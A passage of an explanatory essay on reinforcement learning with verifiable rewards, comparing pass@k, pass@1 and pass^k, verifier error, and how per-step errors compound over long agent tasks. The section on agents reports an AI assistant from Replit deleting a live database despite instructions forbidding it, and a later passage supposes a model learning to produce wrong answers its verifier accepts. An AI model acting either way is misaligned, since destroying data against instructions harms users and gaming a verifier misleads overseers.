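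|---|---|---|
| No help | 10.00 | 30.00 |
| The opening word "Alright" | 13.23 | 35.00 |
| "Alright", plus its own likeliest token at disagreements | 14.74 | 36.67 |
| The trained model's token at disagreements | 18.44 | 43.33 |
| (The trained model by itself) | 19.32 | 40.00 |

The single word recovered 35% of the gain, but this figure is less reliable than it looks. Forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.61%, and the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs. The word probably leads the model to write in a style it learned in pretraining, in which someone talks through a problem at length. Without the word, the base model often started calculating at once.

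The third and fourth rows cleanly separate the two kinds of sharpening. Both versions start with the same word and intervene under the same rule. Committing to the base model's most likely token, a local form of likelihood sharpening, added 1.5 points to the gain from the opening word. Using the trained model's token instead added 5.2. Most of the later benefit therefore came from choosing differently at those points, while committing more firmly to the base model's choice helped little.

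### How a few tokens redirect a response

A small share of tokens can have this much effect because each one becomes part of the text the model continues from. With the insertions, the average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, almost as long as the trained model's 6,504, though the base model still wrote 96% of it. In one successful response, the base model had just added two counts to get 809 and was about to move on. After the program inserted "Wait", the response turned to whether something had been counted twice.

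The trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per response, against 0.3 for the base model, but adding the word alone did not improve the base model. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, such as after a block of formulas, its pass@1 fell to 4.48%. Forcing the word after an "Alright" opening lowered it to 0.26%. A pause helps when there is something to check, but elsewhere it can disrupt reasoning that was going well. They suggest that training may improve a model's ability to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong. The experiment fits that idea but doesn't test it directly.

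The phrase "a few decisions" in the paper's title also understates the intervention. Four per cent of a 6,217-token response is about 250 tokens. In the 38 successful responses that the group examined closely, all to problems that the base model had failed 16 times out of 16, about three quarters of the insertions were ordinary changes of wording. Perhaps only a handful of the 250 mattered, as in the example with four decisive choices, but nobody has yet identified them. The experiment also doesn't show whether the base model would have made those choices by itself in a feasible number of attempts.

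The evidence comes from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters working on mathematics without tools. The tests of opening words and of "Wait" used only one pair of models. Training on longer tasks with tools, where some agents gain coverage, could work differently. The method also can't replace training, because it requires a model that has already been trained and has to run both models at every token.

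At 256 attempts per problem, where the base model had caught up with the trained one, the combination of the two solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, about 6 points more than either model alone. The lead over the trained model is probably real, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 11 points, but the interval for the lead over the base model just includes zero. Mixing whole responses from the two models, in proportions that gave the same pass@1, reached only 61.45%. Combining the models can therefore keep nearly all of the accuracy gained from training while losing less variety. We would expect this from the odds formula if the loss of coverage is a side effect of how people train models and not of the reweighting itself.

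## Decide whether one attempt or many is the right measure

When a base model catches up with its trained version at 256 attempts, the correct answer is somewhere among 256 responses. It is useful only if someone can pick it out, the failed attempts did no harm, and the budget covered all 256. If all three conditions hold, pass@k measures what people can get out of a model. Otherwise, pass@1 is usually the better guide.

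Many attempts are the right measure for a mathematician who wants a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The checker accepts only valid proofs, a failed attempt does no harm, and checking takes little compute. She can leave a model running overnight and ignore 9,999 failures if one attempt works.

Someone writing to a client can ask a model for five drafts and send the best one. But no program reliably tells a tactful email from a clumsy one, so the person has to judge the drafts themselves, and extra drafts help only as long as they are willing to read them. If the model sends the email itself, only the first attempt counts, because that is the one the client reads.

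An agent (a model that acts through tools, such as a mail program or a database) can also do damage when it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. More attempts make such accidents more likely, by the same formula as pass@k. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying something, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 256 attempts will.

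A company can avoid this by letting the agent work on a copy of the database and keeping only changes that pass a check, so whether failures do harm depends on the set-up as well as the task. But a conversation with a customer can't be rerun this way. Yao, Shinn and colleagues point out in *τ-bench* (2024), which tests customer-service agents, that a real agent gets only one chance to serve the user. Their GPT-4o agent cost about 38 cents per task, so 256 attempts at one request would have cost about $97.

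These conditions weaken the argument that RLVR adds little because anyone with a verifier can run the base model a few hundred times and keep the answers that pass. RLVR needs a verifier only during training, on problems with known answers. Afterwards, a user can take the trained model's single answer to a new problem, while someone relying on many attempts from the base model needs a verifier for every new problem.

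### Picking out the right answer

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues made the best-known case for many attempts in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They sampled up to 10,000 responses per problem and distinguished coverage, the share of problems that at least one response solves, from precision, how often one can identify the correct responses. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Several attempts could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

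The 56% is a coverage figure because the unit tests that selected the successful attempts also graded them. A developer with a new bug often has no test for it and would have to write one before sampling could help.

Brown and colleagues also tested problems without an automatic check. On competition maths problems from the MATH benchmark, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. They then chose one answer per problem by majority vote, by the score of a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), or by a combination of the two. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as pass@k minus the success rate after selection, which is 57 points here at 10,000 attempts. A majority vote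 picks the most common answer, so it can't find one that turns up once in a thousand attempts.

Many verifiers fall between a proof checker and a majority vote. Suppose one accepts every right answer and also a share f of the wrong ones. If someone samples until the verifier accepts an answer, the chance that this answer is right is

P(right | accepted) = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and a base model succeeds in 2% of attempts, the verifier accepts 6.9% of the model's answers (2% that are correct and 4.9% that are wrong). The first accepted answer arrives after about 14.5 attempts on average and is correct only 29% of the time. If training raises the model's success rate to 60%, the first answer the same verifier accepts arrives after about 1.6 attempts on average and is correct 97% of the time.

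The table shows this for a limited number of attempts. "Selected" is the chance that at least one answer is accepted and the first accepted answer is right.

| Attempts allowed | Coverage, p = 2% | Selected, p = 2% | Coverage, p = 60% | Selected, p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 7.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| 16 | 27.6% | 19.8% | 100.0% | 96.8% |
| 64 | 72.6% | 28.7% | 100.0% | 96.8% |
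| 256 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 100.0% | 96.8% |

At 256 attempts, the base and sharpened models have practically the same coverage, but the sharpened model gives its user a right answer more than three times as often. It does better with a single unchecked attempt than the base model does with any number of checked ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that, in general, an imperfect verifier works almost as well as a perfect one when there are few attempts, but the success rate reaches a ceiling when there are many.

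Acceptance by this verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1/f, or 20. Reward-directed reweighting also multiplies the odds, so the two gains multiply together. If training multiplies the odds by 148, as in the earlier example, a 2% success rate becomes 75%, and 98% of the answers the verifier then accepts are right. For the untrained model to reach even the 97% in the selection example, the verifier would have to accept only 0.07% of wrong answers instead of 5%.

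A fixed 5% is a simplification. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) lets the false-acceptance rate vary from problem to problem, because a verifier can miss the same errors that the model it checks tends to make. It also cites evidence that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect. A model might also learn during training to write the kind of wrong answer that its verifier accepts. But even if the verifier accepted 20% of the trained model's wrong answers, the first accepted answer would still be right 88% of the time. If the verifier accepted everything, the first answer would be right 60% of the time, twice as often as with the base model and a working verifier.

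Running the same verifier repeatedly doesn't reliably help either. If it accepts a particular mistake 70% of the time, taking the majority of three verdicts raises that to 78%.

### What wrong answers cost

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming exercises. They used each benchmark's original unit tests as the verifier and a much more thorough set of tests to decide which programs were really correct. In one exercise, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. The accepted solution turned decimals into whole numbers, but the original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

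The weaker a model was at a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Some models could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well, but the selection formula predicts much the same pattern without that assumption. Even if every model's mistakes were equally easy to catch, a model that produced fewer right answers would have a larger share of wrong ones among those accepted. Their result is therefore also compatible with stronger models making more convincing errors.

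They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and charged a penalty for each wrong program that passed the tests. With a penalty of 4, and treating computing as free, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. With a high enough penalty it was zero, meaning the model wasn't worth using for the task. In the selection example, accepted answers from the base model are worth using only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 0.41 times the value of a right one, while the limit for the sharpened model is 30 times.

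More attempts can lower the quality of accepted answers, because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the success rate is 60% on half the problems and 2% on the other half, and the verifier again accepts 5% of wrong answers. An answer accepted on the first attempt is right 90% of the time, but one accepted only on the tenth is right 29% of the time, because a problem with nine rejected attempts is almost certainly a hard one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that human experts found the same effect, with more false positives among answers that took more attempts. Judgements by language models underestimated the problem.

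The best number of attempts will vary a lot. Stroebl and colleagues found much higher values for some model families when mistakes carried a small penalty, and they tested only models from 2024 or earlier, on short programs. The ceiling applies more generally, because it follows arithmetically whenever a verifier accepts some wrong answers on a problem.

### When every attempt has to succeed

A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know how often it fails at a task it can do. For this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that all of k independent attempts succeed. For a single task with success probability p,

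pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% chance of succeeding on all eight of eight attempts (pass^8), but a nearly 100% chance of succeeding at least once (pass@8). If c of n recorded attempts succeeded, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all batches of k attempts that contain only successes.

In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a customer, played by a language model, while following a written company policy. It must look up and change records in a database, for example to return one item and exchange another. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in exactly the right state and the agent has given the customer the required information. GPT-4o, then the best model tested, succeeded in 61% of attempts on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

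If GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance of success on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. If it had always solved 61% of the tasks and always failed the rest, its pass^8 would have been 61%. The actual figure lies between the two, so the agent was reliable on some tasks and inconsistent on others.

*τ-bench* is old by the standards of this field, but newer models show the same gap. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. These are some of its percentages:

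| Model | At least one success in 20 (pass@20) | All 20 succeed (pass^20) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 11.8 |

Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, while Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1, with 58.3%, but second on pass^20, with 46.9%. The pass^20 figures are slightly high because the paper treats each task's observed success rate as exact, so a task with 19 successes in 20 still adds 0.36 to the count. GPT-5.2 succeeded all 20 times on 44 tasks, or 8.7%. We also can't tell from the ranking what reinforcement learning contributed, because the models differ in many other ways.

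Pass^k is a strict measure that is easy to misapply. If a thousand customers each make one request, the expected share who get what they asked for is pass@1, regardless of how the failures are distributed across requests. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) calls pass@1 a central measure of practical performance. Pass^k matters when a single failure is unacceptable, or when a company has to decide which requests a model can handle without supervision.

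### Two models with the same average

Two models with the same pass@1 can be useful for different things. For example, model A might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the rest, while model B solves every task half the time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@8 | 50% | 99.6% |
| pass^8 | 50% | 0.4% |

A company could use a few trial runs to find out which kinds of request model A handles, give it those, and send the rest to staff. It could not trust model B to handle any kind of request unsupervised. But model B is much better for someone with a proof checker, because it will prove every theorem in two attempts on average, while model A will never prove more than half of them.

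Yue and colleagues' histograms showed that RLVR tends to push success rates on individual problems towards 0% or 100%. This makes a model more like A, and RLVR also raises the average success rate. Both changes help customer service. The mathematician gets proofs faster, but there may be some she can no longer get.

Average scores can hide these differences. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that success on 50% of tasks of a given length doesn't show whether an agent works consistently or succeeds on some runs and fails badly on others. Even pass^k is an average over tasks, so it can rise while an agent becomes less reliable on some of them. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore compares repeated runs task by task.

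### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how these properties have changed over two years of model releases. They divide reliability into four dimensions, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measure them with twelve metrics:

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently.
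- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, and how much harm results.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, with 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The second was the airline section of τ-bench, cut from 50 tasks to 26 because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted each task five times under normal conditions, with further runs for reworded requests and simulated faults.

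Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability improved less, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules and were better calibrated, meaning that their average confidence was closer to their success rate. On GAIA, however, their confidence was no better at distinguishing the tasks they got wrong from those they got right. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

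It would be a mistake to conclude from this that newer agents are hardly more dependable. The metric for consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

which is 1 for a task that an agent always solves or never solves, and 0 for one it solves half the time. Models A and B score 1 and 0. An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted to separate reliability from accuracy. If an agent improves from 10% to 50% on a task, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, although its chance of succeeding twice in a row rises from 1% to 25%. Slow progress on this metric is compatible with large gains in pass^k.

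The sampling settings may also have put newer models at a disadvantage. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Reasoning models don't allow this, so they ran at their default settings. They were still more reliable than the other models on average, though their reliability had improved less than their accuracy. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found a closer connection between accuracy and reliability in five coding agents on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The more accurate agents were also more consistent, but five agents are too few for a firm conclusion.

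How much reliability a task requires depends on who checks the result. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a good assistant and still be unacceptable working on its own. A programmer who reviews each suggestion acts as a verifier, and will save far more time if they have to reject one suggestion in ten than if they have to reject 49 in 50.

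### Where many attempts are the normal way to work

One success is often enough in formal proof, in searching for a program that meets an exact specification, and in work on open mathematical problems. With a sound checker, f is zero, so the first accepted answer is right however rare right answers are. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, given enough attempts, could beat a single attempt by GPT-4o at writing Lean proofs. The small model Gemma-2B's success rate on programming-contest problems rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000.

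Lost coverage matters in formal proof. If a base model proves a theorem once in a thousand attempts, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly find the proof. If training lowers that rate to one in a million, 10,000 attempts will find it about 1% of the time, and a higher pass@1 on other theorems doesn't help someone who needs this one. In the controlled run by Yue and colleagues, training lowered pass@256 on held-out problems, a net loss of about one in every 13 problems the base model could solve. Those were ordinary maths problems with known answers, but a similar loss in formal proof would leave theorems unproved.

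Comparing models at an equal number of attempts can understate the loss. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the two models tied at 256 attempts each, but the trained model's responses were about twice as long, which suggests that the base model did better for the same money.

People who need coverage could train for it directly by rewarding a group of k attempts if any of them succeeds. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, shows what this does to the update for a single problem: it multiplies the ordinary pass@1 update by

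k × (1 − p)^(k−1)

At k = 8, the factor is 6.9 for a problem with a 2% success rate and 0.013 for one with a 60% success rate. Yu concludes that pass@k is a useful diagnostic but a poor training objective, partly because a problem the model never solves still provides no signal. But pass@1 training has the same weakness. And although the factor doesn't change the direction of the update for any one problem, it shifts the combined update towards problems the model rarely solves, where coverage is at risk.

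Reliable checks are rarer than they seem, even in programming. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same program. In a collection of contest problems, 35 of 122 had tests that rejected some solutions listed as correct. A proof checker is much more trustworthy, though it doesn't verify that the formal statement captures the problem the mathematician had in mind.

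A laboratory that keeps its base model after training can split its attempts between the base and trained models and recover many of the solutions that the trained model no longer finds. The loss is harder to avoid for people who can use only the trained model, which is all that many companies offer.

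## Work out what a gain in per-step reliability does to a long task

The formula for pass^k also describes a long task, with steps in place of attempts. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and all n steps have to be right, then

P(success) = p^n

The horizon H is the number of steps at which the model still succeeds with some chosen probability s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

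H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For 50% success, ln(s) is −0.69. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to minus the error rate, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate.

| Per-step reliability | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Success rate on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 1.0 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 13.5 | 2.1 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 69 | 10.5 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 21 | 61% |
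| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 90% |

Raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a benchmark of single steps, but it halves the error rate and so doubles the horizon. Going from 50% to 60% only extends the horizon from 1 step to 1.4. Halving the error rate by going from 50% to 75% more than doubles the horizon, but 2.4 steps is still too short to be much use.

Reward-directed reweighting multiplies the odds of getting each step right, which multiplies the 50% horizon by nearly the same factor. This horizon is the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without error, and it is very close to 0.69 × (odds + ½). If training raises the odds tenfold, a per-step reliability of 90% becomes 98.9%, and the horizon grows from 6.6 steps to 63. The calculation doesn't require the model to take any step it couldn't take before.

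The same arithmetic applies when task length is measured in time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, considers an agent with a constant chance of failing during each minute the task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and reach 90% only on tasks of about nine minutes.

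These calculations assume that each step has the same chance of success, regardless of what happened on the other steps, and that the model never recovers from a mistake. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, notes that success can fall much more slowly if either assumption fails. For example, a model that gets 1% of steps wrong but repairs nine in ten of its mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so its horizon is 693 steps instead of 69. If steps are independent but differ in difficulty, their probabilities still multiply, and the hardest steps matter most. A task with nineteen steps at 99% and one at 10% has a success rate of 8%. Training could raise that to 74% by bringing the hard step up to 90%.

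The evidence on real models is mixed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that p^n fitted the data better than two other curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

### The pessimistic and optimistic uses of the formula

The best-known use of this formula is an argument against language models. In his 2024 Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, Yann LeCun let e be the probability that any one token takes a response outside the set of correct answers. A response of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. He called models that write one token after another "doomed" and said the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The version of his slide in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive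 LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* adds that the formula assumes independent errors.

How bad this is depends on e. Miranda calculates that the chance of a correct response halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1%, and about every 700 if it is 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, a solution of 6,500 tokens would be right about once in 670 attempts. Yet the trained model in Zhang and colleagues' experiments wrote responses of about that length and solved 19% of its AIME problems on a single attempt. To match this, e would have to be about one in 4,000. The formula allows an error rate that low, but a single success rate can't show whether the formula is right. An error rate that training can reduce this far is also a weak reason to call the whole approach doomed.

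Tokens are also a poor choice of step. A 6,500-token response may contain only a few dozen places where it could really go wrong, so the exponent should be much smaller than the token count.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) made the same two assumptions, which they credited to LeCun, but came to an optimistic conclusion. Their Proposition 1 is the horizon formula above. They point out that improvements compound as errors do, so a model can keep doubling its horizon with smaller and smaller gains in per-step accuracy. Doubling the 50% horizon from 1 step to 2 requires per-step accuracy to rise from 50% to 70.7%, a gain of almost 21 points. Going from 8 steps to 16 takes only 4 points, and going from 64 to 128 takes half a point. A chart of per-step accuracy would show progress levelling off even while the horizon kept doubling.

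This is a good reason not to judge progress by accuracy on short questions. But the half-point gain in accuracy that takes the horizon from 64 to 128 steps halves the error rate, just like the 4-point gain that takes it from 8 to 16. The formula doesn't imply that the smaller gain is easier to achieve, and the last few errors may well be the hardest to remove. Sinha and colleagues also describe the growth as sharp beyond 80% accuracy, but the curve has no threshold there or anywhere else, and at 80% the 50% horizon is still only about 3 steps.

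LeCun's conclusion is compatible with that of Sinha and colleagues. A model with any fixed error rate above zero will fail if the task is long enough, but a low enough error rate will make it dependable on a task of any fixed length. LeCun's argument would rule out a model that works without error forever. Completing a task of 20 or 200 steps requires only an error rate that is low for that length, and RLVR might provide this kind of improvement.

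### A task of twenty steps

A common objection to Yue and colleagues' result uses a task of 20 consecutive steps, each of which the base model gets right half the time. The base model then completes the task with probability 0.5²⁰, or about once in a million attempts. In a thousand attempts, it has about a 0.1% chance of completing the task at least once. It would need about 727,000 attempts to raise that chance to 50%. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it completes the task on the first attempt 82% of the time.

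Suppose someone tests the base model one step at a time, giving it the correct work up to that point and eight tries at the next step. Since it gets each step right half the time, it would succeed at least once in 99.6% of cases. By this test, training has added no new steps, but has made the model nearly certain to get each step right on the first try.

In the twenty-step task, training multiplies the odds of success at each step by 99, which multiplies the odds of finishing by nearly five million. The earlier calculation gave a much smaller gain because it applied its factor of 148 only once, to the odds of the whole response, so a one-in-a-million success remained very rare, at about 0.015%. A model that attempted only the full task would hardly ever produce a success to learn from, so it would probably have to become reliable first on shorter tasks made of the same kinds of step.

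The problems that Yue and colleagues used also take several steps, yet the base model usually caught up within a few hundred attempts. The formula allows for this if only a few of the steps are uncertain. At 50% reliability per step, 256 attempts give the base model an even chance of solving a task with about 8.5 steps. A contest problem with eight or nine uncertain decisions and a lot of routine algebra could fit that description. On the twenty-step task, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is about 1 in 4,000.

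For long tasks, making more attempts is a slow way to compensate for unreliable steps. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of finishing in one attempt. Each time the number of attempts doubles, the length it has an even chance of finishing grows by one horizon, whereas halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the horizon itself. A model with 90% reliability per step needs 1,000 attempts for an even chance at a 69-step task, while a model with 99% reliability needs only one. If the task is twice as long, the first model needs about 1.4 million attempts and the second needs two or three.

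The crossing curves are therefore weak evidence about long tasks. A base model that catches up with the trained model after 256 attempts on contest mathematics could still be far behind after 256 attempts at a task with fifty uncertain steps, even if training had changed the individual steps in the same way. This doesn't count against the deflationary reading for short problems, but it does imply that the number of attempts a base model needs to catch up should grow rapidly as tasks get longer.

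### Whether training sharpened the model or expanded it

Whether training counts as sharpening or expansion depends on what one measures. By the usual rule, it counts as expansion if it makes unsolved problems solvable within the same number of attempts. In the twenty-step example, the base model could already take nearly every step within eight attempts, so training counts as sharpening when we measure single steps. It counts as expansion when we measure the whole task with a thousand attempts, because the base model almost never finishes and the trained model almost always does.

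A claim about what is already in the base model therefore needs to specify a unit, such as a single step or the whole task, as well as a number of attempts before anyone can test it. A base model can fail to complete a task within a thousand attempts even if it can do each step within eight.

At the level of single tokens, the claim that RLVR "only sharpens" a model is trivial, because every change to a model is a reweighting, even distillation. To distinguish RLVR from anything else, the claim has to refer to something longer than a token. But if the unit is a long enough task, almost any improvement in reliability will look like a new ability, even when the model has merely stopped making slips.

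*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* proposes that abilities may seem to appear suddenly as models grow because of the choice of metric. A score that requires a whole answer to be exactly right can jump while the error rate per token changes smoothly. Similarly, in the twenty-step task, raising per-step reliability from 50% to 80% raises the success rate on the whole task from practically zero to only 1.2%, but raising it from 80% to 99% brings the success rate to 82%. If someone recorded only finished tasks, steady improvement in the steps would look like a long period without progress followed by a sudden ability.

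It is fair to call the sudden jump a "mirage" in the sense that nothing discontinuous happened inside the model, but the word is misleading about what the model can do for someone. A company that needs all twenty steps done correctly had no usable system at 80% reliability per step and has one at 99%, even though reliability improved gradually.

Steps show where the knowledge came from, so a defender of the deflationary reading can argue that they are the right unit. This matters for predicting which tasks further training could reach, because a task that includes even one step the base model can never take stays out of reach however reliable the other steps become. But going from one success in a million attempts to four in five is a large gain wherever the knowledge came from.

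### What happens when someone can check each step

The twenty-step example assumes that nobody can tell whether a step was right until the task is over. If a verifier can check each step and the model can retry a step that fails, the base model needs two draws per step on average, so it finishes in about 40 draws, compared with about 20 for the trained model. In that case training halves the work, which is useful but not transformative.

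How much training helps therefore depends on how many steps pass between checks. If a check comes after every m steps, and the model has to redo all m whenever it fails, the expected number of steps it generates is n/p^m. For the twenty-step task this gives:

| A check after every | Steps generated at 50% reliability | Steps generated at 99% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 40 | 20 |
| 5 steps | 640 | 21 |
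| 10 steps | 20,480 | 22 |
| 20 steps | 21 million | 24 |

These figures assume a perfect verifier. The verifier in the selection example accepts 5% of wrong answers. With that verifier, a step that passes is right 95% of the time for the base model and 99.95% of the time for the trained one. Over 20 steps, the base model finishes correctly 38% of the time and the trained model 99% of the time. Checking every step greatly improves the base model's chance of finishing correctly, but the model still needs more reliable steps or a better verifier to be dependable.

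Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how far correction at each step can take a model without further training. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The program made a separate request to gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model, for every move. Each request contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position.

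The program had no verifier. It asked for the same move several times and accepted an answer once that answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

This is the formula for likelihood sharpening, with k in place of α and one move in place of a whole response. If the model gets one move in a thousand wrong, its 50% horizon without voting is 693 moves, and it has practically no chance of reaching a million. A lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion, so the expected number of errors in the whole puzzle is about 0.001. In the actual run, the program completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

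The program also discarded any response that was badly formatted or ran past a length limit, because Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that such responses were often signs of confused reasoning. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, the kind of repeated mistake that voting handles badly. One move still took 18 rounds of voting before an answer had a large enough lead.

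In the experiment, sharpening each move turned a model that would have failed within a few thousand moves into a system that finished a million, so the gains from sharpening can be enormous. But these gains took no extra training, so someone who can divide a task this way has less need of RLVR.

Voting requires the right move to be more likely than any wrong one. In the twenty-step example, with a single wrong alternative at each step, voting would not help a 50% model, because both answers would be equally likely to win. Rewarding correct answers can make the right step more likely even when it starts out less likely than a wrong one, whereas voting would make it rarer still. The compute needed for voting also grows exponentially with the number of moves per request, since two long sequences of moves seldom match exactly.

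The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well because the prompt gave the strategy, the steps are clearly defined, a few numbers describe the position completely, and answers can be compared exactly. A programmer restructuring a large codebase can run tests, but a poor design decision may pass them all for weeks before it causes trouble. In a legal argument or scientific analysis, someone may notice an early misreading only when they examine the finished work. Some steps are also irreversible, so even an immediate check comes too late. Sharpening makes the largest difference in work like this, where only the reliability of the steps themselves keeps the whole task from failing.

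## Check whether errors along a task are independent

The horizon formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success and that a single error ruins the task. Language models break these assumptions in several ways, which changes how much a gain in per-step reliability helps.

### A simple task repeated many times

Sinha and colleagues looked for changes in reliability using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure came from carrying out the steps. The prompt contained a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with only the new total.

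They gave this task to seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant reliability of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models lasted longer, although most of the smaller ones were also nearly perfect on a single step.

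The models could look up numbers, or add pairs of numbers, almost without error for a long time. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to add a given number to a running total, and they did much worse when they also had to look the number up. The difficulty seems to be keeping track of the total while doing something else. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes a similar test on Qwen3 models of the same sizes, in which a written counter that went up by one each turn stayed correct where the running sum had failed. The same model can therefore be much more reliable at one kind of step than at another that looks almost as easy.

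Sinha and colleagues scored each turn relative to the model's previous answer, so a total that was wrong only because of an earlier mistake did not count as a new one. Accuracy per turn still fell as the runs went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The decline could have come from the conversation's growing length or from the model's own earlier wrong answers. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

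Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more wrong answers, an effect called self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose. This makes sense for models that learned to continue a text in the most likely way, because a list of wrong answers probably continues with another wrong answer.

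*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a related effect in seven open-weight models answering multiple-choice science questions. When the conversation already contained wrong answers, more than 75% of the models' mistakes repeated one of them. Each question has three wrong options, so by chance about a third of mistakes would repeat an earlier wrong answer if only one had appeared, and more would if several had.

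The evidence from agents is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, but an agent might also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know how to do the step correctly.

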